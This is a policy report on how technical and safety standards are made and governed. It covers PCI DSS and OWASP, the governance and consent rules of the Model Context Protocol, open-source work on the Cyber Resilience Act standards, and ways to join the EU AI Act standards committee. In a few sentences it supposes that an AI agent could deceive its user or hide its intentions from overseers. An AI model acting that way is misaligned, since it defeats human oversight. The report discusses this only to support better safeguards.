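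The council had to tell businesses how to write secure web applications, and OWASP had already published guidance on that. *Selecting a Coding Standard for PCI DSS* (2010), a software developer's blog post, notes that the card standard suggested using OWASP's guidance for web applications. Out-Law News, a legal news service, likewise describes section 6.5 as relying on secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's. Perforce's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) Requirement Enforcement* summarises the 2018 version, in which the first weakness in that section is injection, where an attacker slips commands into the data a program receives. Injection had also headed OWASP's own list for years.

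The card standard also addressed the problem of frozen versions. *PCI Requirement 6.5*, a page by the auditing firm KirkpatrickPrice, quotes a rule that when industry best practices change, "the current best practices must be used". OWASP could therefore change what an auditor expected of a shop by revising its guidance, without a vote at the card council. References to OWASP also spread through the policies of individual organisations. Stanford University IT, for instance, tells developers working on its card payment services to follow professional guidelines and gives an OWASP text as the example.

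Compliance did not guarantee security. Out-Law News reports that the American supermarket chain Hannaford Bros. passed its card security audit and then lost 4.2 million card numbers to hackers, which led to more than 2,000 cases of fraud. A newer version of the standard has since replaced the 2018 version and rearranged its requirements.

### Why safety rules spread less readily

Many people read OWASP's guidance voluntarily, but it became an obligation for shops because the card companies had money at stake and could require it by contract. TCP/IP and HTML needed no such contract once they had enough users, because a company that adopts a common message format gets most of the benefit itself when its product can connect to everyone else's. Adopting a safety rule means running tests, accepting delays and leaving out features, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

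Suppose a safeguard costs an AI company $1 million and prevents $5 million of harm, but only a tenth of that harm would have fallen on the company. Society gains $4 million overall, but the company spends $1 million to save $500,000, and a competitor that leaves the safeguard out can charge less. Wider adoption does not necessarily change this, because the safeguard gets no cheaper for the company when another competitor installs it.

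Mistakes in a message format also show up at once, because messages fail and customers complain. A product without a safeguard may run well, perhaps faster, until there is an accident. Somebody therefore has to check whether companies follow a safety rule, and that costs money too.

There are exceptions, since companies want to protect their own systems and a large customer can refuse to buy without certain safeguards. Insurance or legal liability can also make a company bear more of the harm it causes. In the example above, the safeguard pays for itself once the company bears more than a fifth of the harm. But someone has to arrange this, and a volunteer community can rarely do so by publishing a good text.

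### The Model Context Protocol

AI agents are models that act through software tools, for instance by searching a company's files or sending an email. The protocols that connect agents to tools are a good test case because the same documents contain both message formats and safety rules. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Before MCP, according to the analyst firm Futurum Group, developers had to write custom code for every combination of model, tool and data source. With MCP, the maker of a tool or database runs a "server" that any compatible AI application can connect to.

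Developers adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP) quickly. In December 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) project reported 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits developers use to build with MCP, as well as support in ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, all competitors of Anthropic's Claude. By July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers counted nearly half a billion downloads a month. Actual use grew too. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise* reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many calls to tools through MCP in August as in January.

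These figures come from organisations that promote the protocol, and automated systems can download the same package many times. API Evangelist's *The Model Context Protocol Standard* (2026) found 3,060 providers with some kind of MCP material in July, but only 672 of them published a server that outsiders could reach. Still, the main AI companies have all adopted a competitor's protocol, which is stronger evidence than any download count.

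Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents communicate with each other, has followed a similar course. It started with more than 50 partner organisations and had over 150 by July 2025, according to *MCP vs A2A in 2026* (2026). IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A that August. Developers settled on both protocols in less time than the national bodies would have needed to write a first standard.

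MCP also changes quickly. The July 2026 version broke compatibility with earlier ones by removing the sessions that had linked a series of messages. The maintainers promise at least twelve months' notice before they remove a feature marked as outdated. In Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), they committed to a new version every March and September, starting on 30 March 2027. Proposals that are not ready must wait for the next version.

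### Who controls MCP

Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) under a procedure its maintainers introduced in July 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). That December, Anthropic donated the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 and received a seat on the governing board, The Stack reported. The board controls the budget and admits new projects but does not decide what goes into the protocol.

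That power belongs to the maintainers. Under the governance rules of the Model Context Protocol, a group of core maintainers votes on proposals every two weeks, and the lead maintainers can veto any decision. The lead maintainers also appoint and remove core maintainers. Only they can propose changes to the governance rules, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve those changes. The two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work for Anthropic (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP Maintainer Roundtable*, 2026; Model Context Protocol, announcement of Delimarsky's promotion, 2026). The core maintainers include employees of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

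The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's rules give seats to individuals and reserve none for companies. The project says this is meant to prevent capture, meaning control of the text by a single organisation for its private benefit. The rule probably helps a little, since a company cannot replace a maintainer who resigns or changes employer. But maintainers still have employers, and two Anthropic staff kept the final say after the company donated the protocol. Rivals could copy the text under its open licence and start their own version, but they would then face the same penalty for choosing differently from others that made MCP successful.

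MCP is therefore closer to WHATWG than to a group of unpaid enthusiasts. Outsiders can contribute, but most of the people who make the decisions work for companies whose products use the protocol. Competition among those companies limits what any one of them can do, but it does not give a say in the protocol to people who are affected by AI agents and do not build them.

### What MCP requires for safety

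The most important safety rules in MCP concern consent. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), in its November version, says that an application "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The document follows an IETF convention under which words like "MUST" and "SHOULD" have their special binding or advisory meaning only in capitals, and the "must" in the consent rule is in lower case. The maintainers concede that MCP "cannot enforce" these principles at the protocol level and say that developers SHOULD build consent into their applications.

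The Model Context Protocol (2026) is stricter about messages than about consent. Its July 2026 version states that software MUST NOT send certain error codes left over from earlier versions. An application without a consent screen can still connect to every server, but the software at the other end may misinterpret a wrong error code.

This is defensible, because a server that receives a request to run a tool cannot tell whether a person approved it. However, a specification can require behaviour that no message can prove, as W3C's accessibility guidelines do, and leave the checking to auditors. The Linux Foundation's MCP certification, launched in September 2026, does not provide that checking, because it tests whether engineers understand the protocol and does not test products. About a quarter of the exam covers security and governance.

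Some of MCP's security rules bind developers. Since July 2026, an application must check which login server issued a reply before exchanging it for access to a user's account, so that an attacker cannot pass off one login server as another. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft posted at the IETF that expired on 3 December, therefore goes too far in stating that MCP defines no binding security requirements. But these rules cover account access, where companies have their own reasons to prevent theft. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* concludes that the July overhaul shifted critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

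Consent becomes harder to define as agents work for longer without supervision. In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol project described a draft extension for transferring files. The application asks the user for approval before it sends a file, but if no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the file is sent. The strength of the safeguard then depends on that policy, which the company running the agent writes.

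None of this deals with alignment. An agent could deceive its user while sending valid MCP messages. CoSAI (2026), a security guide written in collaboration with Anthropic and MCP's maintainers, expressly excludes general questions of model safety and alignment beyond their security implications. The protocol may still be useful to people who work on those questions. Clare Liguori, a core maintainer from Amazon, told the Agentic AI Foundation's panel that MCP gives companies a "control point" where they can restrict what agents do. A regulator or a customer could require controls at that point, even though the protocol does not.

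### Why use is not enough in EU law

Following MCP gives a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, however many others use it, because only CEN, CENELEC or ETSI can issue a harmonised standard. A European committee could still use parts of the text. The specification's Apache licence lets others copy and adapt it on simple conditions, so copyright should be less of an obstacle than usual. Timing is a bigger obstacle, because the Commission assesses and cites a particular edition of a European standard, while MCP's maintainers plan to publish a new version every six months. The card industry could tell shops to follow whatever guidance was current, but a similar clause in a harmonised standard would let a private group change the conditions for a legal presumption without the Commission assessing the change. That would be hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *James Elliott*.

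European drafters would probably do better to leave the message formats to the community and write down the duties that change more slowly, such as when an agent needs a person's approval and what record it must keep. MCP's maintainers left these duties as advice, and companies have the least reason to adopt them unless a law or a customer requires it.

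## Open-source foundations and the Cyber Resilience Act standards

Open-source developers have already dealt with the system that is producing the AI Act's standards. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, alarmed many of them when the Commission proposed it in 2022. Several of their foundations then organised to help write the law's harmonised standards.

The act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, but not web services. Manufacturers must list the software components in a product, fix vulnerabilities (security flaws) without delay and normally provide security updates for free. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had 24 hours to report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting and 72 hours to send more details (Fermigier, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The other duties start on 11 December 2027.

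The 2022 proposal posed a problem for open-source developers because companies build free code into products its authors never see. It applied to software supplied in the course of a "commercial activity", but it was unclear where that began. Developers feared that a small project selling technical support might count as a manufacturer, with all of a manufacturer's duties.

### What changed in the law

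The final act exempts individual contributors and projects that make no money. It also creates a new legal role, the open-source software steward, for organisations such as foundations that support software without selling it. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers. *The EU Cyber Resilience Act and Software Standards* (Vilas Gomez, 2026) lists these duties as having a cybersecurity policy, notifying authorities of vulnerabilities they know attackers are exploiting, and encouraging people to share information about vulnerabilities.

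Developers won these changes from legislators before the joint work on standards began. The European Parliament adopted its position on the agreed text on 12 March 2024, according to a draft standardisation request from the European Commission, and the foundations announced their joint initiative three weeks later. They could still influence the Commission's later guidance on open source, which they commented on in 2025. In July 2026, the Commission published non-binding guidance that, according to Fermigier, clarified the meaning of "commercial activity" in the developers' favour.

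The open-source community also gained from the standards request itself, in which the Commission asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for 41 standards in February 2025. The Open Source Initiative's *CRA standards request draft published* notes that this was the first European request to expressly mention open source. According to Vilas Gomez, the standards bodies had to plan how the open-source community would participate where relevant, and their reports to the Commission had to include evidence that they had made this possible. These clauses gave the community a claim to be heard, but no vote and no right to have its text accepted.

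### How the foundations organised

In the joint initiative, the Apache, Blender, Eclipse, OpenSSL, PHP, Python and Rust foundations planned to write specifications for secure software development based on existing open-source practices. In the PHP Foundation's *Joining Forces for Open Source Cybersecurity Standards* (2024), they expressed a modest hope that these specifications "could inform" the work of at least one European standards body.

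In September 2024 the initiative became the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group (ORC), hosted by the Eclipse Foundation. Eclipse gave it access to standards bodies and the Commission that a mailing list could not have obtained. The foundation has liaison status with CEN and CENELEC and takes part in the Commission's expert group on the act. It is also a member of ETSI, which organisations can join directly.

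ORC is open to volunteers but depends on paid staff and large companies. The Eclipse Foundation counts more than 50 ORC members, including Nokia, Mercedes-Benz, Microsoft, Red Hat and Google as well as open-source foundations. The co-chairs in 2025 were Timo Perala, who works for Nokia, and van Gulik. Eclipse provides a programme manager and a technical lead, Tobie Langel, who sends members a weekly list of committee meetings (for example, *ORC WG key stakeholder coordination*). A volunteer with a day job would struggle to follow dozens of drafts without that help. The companies have good reason to support the work because they are the manufacturers under the act and their products contain the volunteers' code.

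Linux Foundation Europe and OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security group, started a parallel effort with support from companies such as Arm and Ericsson. Germany's Open Source Business Alliance sought a place in DIN, the national standards body.

### The draft on vulnerability handling

JTC 13, the CEN-CENELEC committee for cybersecurity, writes the "horizontal" standards, which apply to all kinds of product. One of them, the draft standard prEN 40000-1-3, sets out how manufacturers should receive reports of vulnerabilities, and how they should fix and disclose those vulnerabilities. It matters to open-source developers because many of the vulnerabilities will be in their code.

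Early in 2025, ORC members first tried to influence the draft by writing text on open source and stewards, but the text did not stay in. It mostly reworded the act, as Perala told members in *Open source will be discussed in CEN/CENELEC WG9 PT3 call*. That is a fair reason to cut a passage, because a standard should add detail that the law lacks.

Over the summer the drafting team received many comments about open source, some complaining that it was missing. After a new ORC staff member took up the matter, the team set aside two hours on 24 September 2025 to discuss the comments and proposed changes. Most ORC members could not attend. Juan Rico, Eclipse's manager for ORC, told the list that the session was only for CEN and CENELEC members and promised to report the outcome.

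The draft that went to public enquiry that December, which iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* reproduces in part, does deal with open source:

- An introductory paragraph includes stewards and the maintainers of non-commercial projects among the people a manufacturer should keep in touch with.
- A note tells manufacturers to name the steward as the producer of any component it supports.
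- A binding requirement makes manufacturers map the upstream projects they depend on, "including open source", so that they can coordinate with them when someone finds a vulnerability.

The draft does not identify who proposed these passages. They could have come from ORC, a national body or the drafting team. The timing suggests that the open-source comments had some effect, but it is weak evidence that they led to any particular sentence. The draft is also addressed to manufacturers. Vilas Gomez expected the harmonised standards to clarify how stewards should meet their own duties, but the draft contains little guidance on this.

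Earlier community work is easier to see in the draft, which requires a machine-readable bill of materials and gives SPDX and CycloneDX as examples of widely used formats. It cites an ISO/IEC number only for SPDX but otherwise treats the two alike. The draft includes both formats because people already used them, and neither community needed to persuade the drafting group.

OpenChain's security specification, another community text, benefited less from formal recognition than its promoters hoped. OpenChain celebrated in September 2025 when CEN-CENELEC slides on the act's standards cited the specification, ISO/IEC 18974, alongside three ISO/IEC documents on handling vulnerabilities. The December draft's list of building blocks includes those three documents but not OpenChain's specification.

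### Whose voices the committees heard

The closed session in September provoked an argument on ORC's public mailing list. Salve J. Nilsen, who works on security for CPAN, the archive of code for the Perl language, called the lack of access "a disaster". Nilsen also complained that, on ORC's own side, only well-organised communities had a place in the discussion, while many products depend on small projects that one or two unpaid people maintain. If the standards are too demanding, these maintainers can walk away. Another member, Lars, agreed but thought the system would not change in time, and urged everyone to prepare for public enquiry.

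That route was open to more people but awkward to use. Lars warned that the procedure differed in every EU country and might require registration. In Lithuania, people could comment from 19 December 2025 to 15 February 2026, according to the enquiry page for CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025). BSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*, the British page for the same draft, shows 34 comments. ORC's staff helped by tracking consultations and offering to act as a proxy for people who needed one.

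*Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an OpenSSF finding that 66 per cent of open-source practitioners were unaware of the compliance deadline and unready for it. Although ORC could give the committees useful expertise, it could not claim to know what most maintainers wanted.

### How ETSI opened its drafts

ETSI is writing many of the "vertical" standards, which each cover one type of product, such as browsers, routers or password managers. In late 2025 it put drafts on a public GitLab site, where developers could file comments much as they would report a bug. Maris, a policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative, told ORC's list in *Give your feedback on the CRA's vertical standards!* that drafts of such standards had never been public before. Maris added that many of ETSI's rapporteurs, who lead the drafting, came from the open-source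 community.

The site was still less open than an ordinary open-source project, because people could not edit the text directly or reply to others' comments. It collected suggestions without the public debate that IETF working groups use to test objections.

ETSI's *How to comment on the draft standards* (2026) asks for the section concerned, the exact words to add or delete, and a short reason. ETSI's working group would note a comment without concrete wording but not act on it. The guide also bans text generated by large language models because of the copyright risk. ETSI promised to publish its decision on every comment. From 16 April 2026, it could no longer guarantee that comments on the site would affect the first edition, and it told people to send them through their national bodies as well.

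Even early comments were limited in what they could change. In December 2025, ETSI's rapporteurs held online public sessions on draft standards for products such as firewalls and antivirus software. In *CRA Standardization deep-dive sessions*, Bournique (2025), one of the rapporteurs, advised people to propose solutions to specific requirements because major structural changes were by then unlikely. Bournique also explained that the ETSI standards would not define a steward, and that if any standard did, it would be a horizontal one.

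ETSI opened the drafts that mattered less to the foundations' legal position, while CEN and CENELEC kept the horizontal drafts within their committees until public enquiry. Access during the enquiry varied by country. In Germany, DIN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2026) listed the vulnerability-handling draft for sale from €124.80.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

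CEN and CENELEC published the first two Cyber Resilience Act standards on 18 November 2026. EN 40000-1-1 defines vocabulary, and EN 40000-1-2 sets out general principles for managing security throughout a product's life. More than 30 other standards are still in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

The published principles may never give a manufacturer a presumption of conformity. *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports no plans to cite them in the Official Journal. The company expects a citation for only one of the horizontal standards, the one on vulnerability handling, which was due by 30 August and was still a draft in mid-November. If the company is right, the few passages on open source in that draft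 could matter more than anything in the standards already published.

ETSI opened 17 final drafts to public enquiry in August 2026, with closing dates from mid-September to mid-November. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act* reported that the final versions were expected in December. On 10 November the Commission extended the deadlines for all the product-specific standards and some of the horizontal ones by three months. This moved the deadline for the product-specific standards from 30 October 2026 to the end of January 2027.

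### What carries over to AI

JTC 21 works under the same CEN-CENELEC rules as JTC 13, so a group with ideas about AI safety should expect similar obstacles. The group will need people inside the committee or a national body well before public enquiry, and it should bring exact wording that adds to what the law already says. ETSI's experiment shows that a recognised European body can publish unfinished drafts while working on a Commission request, but CEN and CENELEC would have to choose to do the same for the AI Act's standards.

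If the Commission ever requests standards for general-purpose AI models, it could help by naming independent AI safety researchers in the request, as it named the open-source community, and by asking for evidence that they took part.

Open-source developers and AI safety researchers differ mainly in what they want. The developers organised because the Cyber Resilience Act threatened their own work, and they mostly asked for clear and limited duties. Companies that used their code wanted much the same, so it was easy for Nokia or Microsoft to support ORC. AI safety researchers who worry that a model might deceive its overseers would often be asking AI companies to do more testing at their own expense, so they have less reason to expect those companies to fund the campaign. The AI Act also puts few duties on the researchers, so they can ignore its standards without much effect on their own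 work.

The foundations had existed for years before the act, so they could immediately sign agreements and apply for liaison status. AI safety has research institutes and charities that could do this too, but it has no equivalent of Apache or Eclipse, which have long looked after code that whole industries use.

The engineers also had more established practice to build on. The vulnerability-handling draft draws on existing ISO/IEC standards and turns some of their recommendations into requirements. Companies had been receiving vulnerability reports and publishing fixes for decades, so the drafters could debate how strict the requirements should be. They would first have to agree on a method if they were writing a test for whether an AI model hides its intentions.

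## Ways into the EU's harmonised AI standards

Someone who wants to change a sentence in a JTC 21 standard can become an expert for a national standards body or take part through a liaison organisation or an Annex III organisation. People outside the committee can comment in the public enquiry or take their argument to the European Commission, which reviews the drafts and decides whether to cite the finished standard.

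| Way in | Cost | Time | Confidentiality | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National standards body | Usually a fee, plus unpaid time and travel | Often years of meetings | Drafts and discussions are confidential | Writes text and can influence the country's vote |
| Liaison organisation | Staff time, travel and any liaison fee | An application, then the same meetings | Same duty | Writes text, no vote |
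| Annex III organisation | Expert's time; EU grants cover much of the organisation's costs | Same meetings | Same duty | Writes text and can lead a group, no vote |
| Public enquiry | Own time, and in some countries the price of the draft | About twelve weeks, sometimes less | No committee duties, but the draft is under copyright | Written comments through the national body |
| Advice to the Commission | Own time | Any time, preferably before the enquiry | No committee duties, but no access to early drafts | The Commission has no vote but can refuse to cite the standard |

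### Joining the committee

A nominated expert can usually also sit on the national committee that decides the country's vote, so one well-prepared person may affect both the wording and the vote. Some AI safety groups have taken this route. People from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, attended JTC 21's November plenary as members of national delegations, according to the December issue of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

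Only an organisation can have liaison status, so an individual researcher has to find one to represent. CEN-CENELEC Guide 25, on cooperation with outside organisations, sets out the terms. OWASP joined JTC 21 as a liaison organisation. A liaison organisation's experts can argue for their text in the same meetings as the national experts, but they need a supportive national body to defend it in a vote.

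The Annex III organisations have no vote either, but one of them runs the working group responsible for several of the main drafts. The European Commission described their roles in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, provides the convenor of Working Group 2, which covers risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in all the working groups, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. ECOS, the environmental organisation, seems mostly to follow the work without joining the technical discussions.

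These organisations can also comment when a draft goes to a ballot inside the committee. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, ETUC's task force met on 13 June 2025, agreed a single set of comments on two such drafts and sent them to Working Group 2, which discussed them along with many others.

An academic can join through one of these organisations. ANEC's experts include Malcolm Fisk, a professor of ageing at the University of Central Lancashire. However, ANEC's experts represent consumers and ETUC's represent workers, so a researcher worried about deceptive AI models would first have to convince the organisation that the problem matters to the people it represents.

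### Who can read, write and vote at each stage

The Commission writes the standardisation request after consulting the standards bodies, the Annex III organisations and other interested groups. Representatives of EU governments approve it, and the national standards bodies decide whether to accept it. This stage is the best time to propose a new subject, because a standard on something the Commission did not request cannot give a presumption of conformity.

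Experts from the national bodies and the admitted organisations write the text, and during drafting only people involved in the committee's work can read it. The Commission had seven officials registered as observers in February 2026, five of them from the unit of its AI Office that supervises how the AI Act is implemented. They attend meetings, explain the law and review drafts, but do not write the standards or vote on them. A draft moves on when the experts agree, unanimously if possible. Outsiders can follow each standard's scope and timetable in ETUC's newsletter, which refers them to their national body for details.

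In November 2025, the Commission told the committee that it would assess the draft of every requested standard before the public enquiry, using the same kind of assessment that decides whether a standard is fit for citation. This lets the Commission object while the text is still easy to change, but it may also make drafters hesitate to accept a later comment that alters a clause the Commission has already approved.

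At public enquiry, anyone in a country with a CEN or CENELEC member can read the draft and comment on it without belonging to the national body, but only national bodies vote. The country rule makes commenting harder for open communities, whose members often live all over the world. A developer in India or the United States has no national body in the European system, so they have to find a European colleague to submit the comment.

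The working group decides what to do with the comments, so outsiders again depend on people inside. If a formal vote follows, the national bodies can accept or reject the revised text, and those that vote yes may suggest only minor edits. The Commission alone then decides whether to cite the published standard.

### Confidentiality and copyright

Participants must keep working drafts confidential. If they use meeting information that is not in the official minutes, a code of conduct also forbids them to identify another participant or that person's employer without consent.

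These rules prevent open communities from solving problems in public, as they are used to doing. An OWASP member who receives a JTC 21 draft, for example, cannot post a difficult clause on a mailing list and ask for better wording. The community can partly avoid this problem by developing its own text in public before submitting it.

Communities also need to take care over copyright, because contributors assign the rights to exploit their text to CEN-CENELEC, for the benefit of the national standards bodies. The original owner may keep using the contribution as long as this "does not adversely affect the exploitation of the common work". Publishing a long passage for free when it also appears in a standard on sale could arguably have such an effect. A community that wants to keep its text free should settle this before contributing.

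In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on lobbying, tried to find out more about who writes the standards by asking the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission replied that it did not hold them, and later explained that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, not the expert's employer.

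The group complained to the European Ombudsman, and the dispute centred on the court ruling that gave the public access to harmonised standards. The Commission argued that the ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, because a draft is not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites the standard. It added that it would have to refuse access to them because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process.

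The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration but suggested ways the Commission could encourage more transparency at the standards bodies. The suggestions do not oblige CEN and CENELEC to open their meetings or publish their drafts.

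### What happens to an outsider's comment

A researcher in Denmark might find that a draft on human oversight requires a stop button but no test of whether the button works during a long task. The researcher can propose a new sentence, with a short reason, through the Danish national body's website. The Danish deadline for comments may be earlier than the European one.

The Danish committee considers the comment when it decides what to send to JTC 21 and how to vote. Under the internal regulations of CEN and CENELEC, a draft passes if at least 55 per cent of the national bodies voting are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions are left out of both counts. If 20 national bodies vote yes or no, at least 11 must vote yes, but a few large countries voting no could still defeat the draft.

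The working group tries to reach consensus on whether to accept, reword or reject each comment, without a separate vote on the researcher's sentence. If another country has asked for a weaker clause, the experts look for a compromise or turn one of the countries down. If they reject the Danish comment, Denmark can vote no in a later formal vote. Denmark has only about six million people, so its vote will worry the drafters more if other countries share its complaint. When the reaction to a draft is very negative, the group may have to rewrite large parts of it and hold a second enquiry, as Pouget and colleagues explain.

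The researcher can strengthen the comment by connecting it to the law. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar. A candidate for citation must include an Annex ZA, which matches the standard's clauses to the law's requirements. If the annex lists a clause as covering Article 14, but that clause would let a provider install a button that does not work, the Commission has a reason to refuse citation. Drafters have to take that risk more seriously than one person's preference for an extra test.

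### Leaving material out

A working group can also reach agreement by cutting the disputed passage, along with any presumption of conformity it would have given. Someone who keeps objecting to a weak safeguard may therefore end up with no safeguard in the text.

Some contributors to the risk management standard offered text for a catalogue of AI risks. Working Group 2 set it aside, reportedly to finish the main standard sooner, and planned to return to it as a separate project in 2026. This could matter a good deal for AI safety, because a catalogue could name hazards that a provider might not think of or might prefer not to look for. Without one, the standard can require providers to identify the risks of their systems but still let them decide which risks to list.

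### The Commission's review in February 2025

In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and its in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act. They used a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed for the outside consultants who do this work in other fields. Under the checklist, a requirement should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. The standard should not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably, and its requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

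The officials found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, with how the standards fitted together, and with their structure and scope. These faults are serious because a company has to use the standards together. For example, if the risk management standard leaves the choice of test to the robustness standard, and the robustness standard assumes that the company has already chosen one, the company has no test to run.

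Outsiders can use the checklist to judge which proposals are likely to be accepted. "Providers should consider whether the model is deceptive" would fail, because two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A proposal with a defined test and a way to record the result has a better chance. However, the Commission does not seem to apply every criterion rigidly, since it later cited a quality management standard, which is largely about how a company organises its work.

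The Commission also told JTC 21 that it could not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management. That international standard, published in 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. The Commission found that its overall objective and its definition of "risk" differed from those of the AI Act. ISO management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Insurance against lawsuits, for example, could reduce a company's risk in the ISO sense but would do little for the people its system harmed.

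Later in 2025 the Commission read the cybersecurity draft and listed the improvements it needed to qualify for citation. The drafting team responded by rewriting it comprehensively. Outsiders may therefore achieve more by convincing Commission officials that a draft falls short of the law than by sending comments to the working group. The officials do talk to outsiders, and met Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 to answer its questions.

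This influence has limits. The Commission says it is "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance" if the text meets the legal requirements and the drafters followed the proper procedure. Officials can object that a draft does not ensure human oversight, but they cannot choose between two adequate tests of that oversight. Outsiders also have to advise officials without seeing the draft, which is confidential. The Commission has said it will reconsider writing its own common specifications if the finished standards prove inadequate.

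### The acceleration of October 2025

By autumn 2025 JTC 21 had missed both its deadlines. The CEN-CENELEC Technical Board, which oversees the whole standards programme, adopted exceptional measures at its 14 to 16 October meeting. The November issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes the two main ones. If the vote at public enquiry is positive, CEN and CENELEC may publish a standard without a formal vote. The board also asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive those drafts for information and final comments.

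Skipping the formal vote saves time, but it gives national bodies less influence after the enquiry. If the enquiry vote is the last one, countries vote before they know what will happen to their comments. A national body that likes most of a draft but wants one important change must either vote yes and hope the change is made, or vote no to a text it mostly supports. The Danish researcher in the example would need to persuade the national committee during the enquiry that the missing test was worth a no vote.

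The small drafting groups exclude newcomers by design. This is defensible because a new expert needs time to learn why the text contains its existing compromises, and Working Group 2 already had more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the risk management draft. But the Commission attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, and limiting the groups to existing participants does nothing to fix that. New experts could still comment when the draft returned to the working group, but by then the main choices would be hard to reopen. Some experts in the working groups objected to the measures, and the committee's chair took their concerns into account when preparing the implementation plan.

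A decision of 30 September also made it harder to introduce new subjects. The board postponed registering any project not directly linked to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and the responsible working group had dealt with the comments. A group that wanted JTC 21 to start a standard on a subject such as detecting deception in AI models would have to wait unless it could show that the request already covered the subject.

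Newcomers still had some openings in December 2025, when ETUC's newsletter noted that the draft on datasets needed more contributions. A data quality expert who joined that month could have helped write the text, while a risk management expert would mostly have been commenting on what others had written. A draft's stage may therefore matter as much as its subject to people deciding where to contribute.

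### Where the AI Act standards stand

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only one of the requested standards to have completed the whole process. It supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a documented system for complying with the law. Working Group 2 agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025. The enquiry opened on 30 October, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, and closed on 22 January 2026.

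Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had already announced the standard's publication in July. The October date in European Parliament Research's timeline therefore fits the citation better than the publication.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC took part from the start and argued for clearer requirements on consumer protection and accountability. This shows that an organisation without a vote can take part in developing a standard from the first draft to approval. It is hard to tell which sentences ANEC changed, because the drafts and minutes are confidential.

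JTC 21 presented a new calendar in November 2025 for the other requested standards, still in development, with strict time limits for dealing with comments. ETUC reported the following plans that December.

| Standard | Plan in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Finish the draft by mid-December |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Start the enquiry on 23 January 2026 |
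| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Start the enquiry on 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Start the enquiry by February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Finish the rewrite by Christmas and deal with comments by the end of January 2026 |
| Datasets | Produce a working draft by early 2026 |
| Bias | Produce a working draft by early 2026 |

JTC 21 was regularly updating these target dates. The committee also depends on SC 42 for some supporting standards, including one on AI system logs. That draft was in a joint enquiry until 10 February 2026, and JTC 21's leaders told their experts to seek any changes to it through their national bodies.

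The October 2025 measures were supposed to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. Only EN 18286 met this target, and it gives companies only limited legal protection. A provider that follows it can claim a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but has no cited standard for showing that the AI system itself is accurate and secure, or that people can control it.

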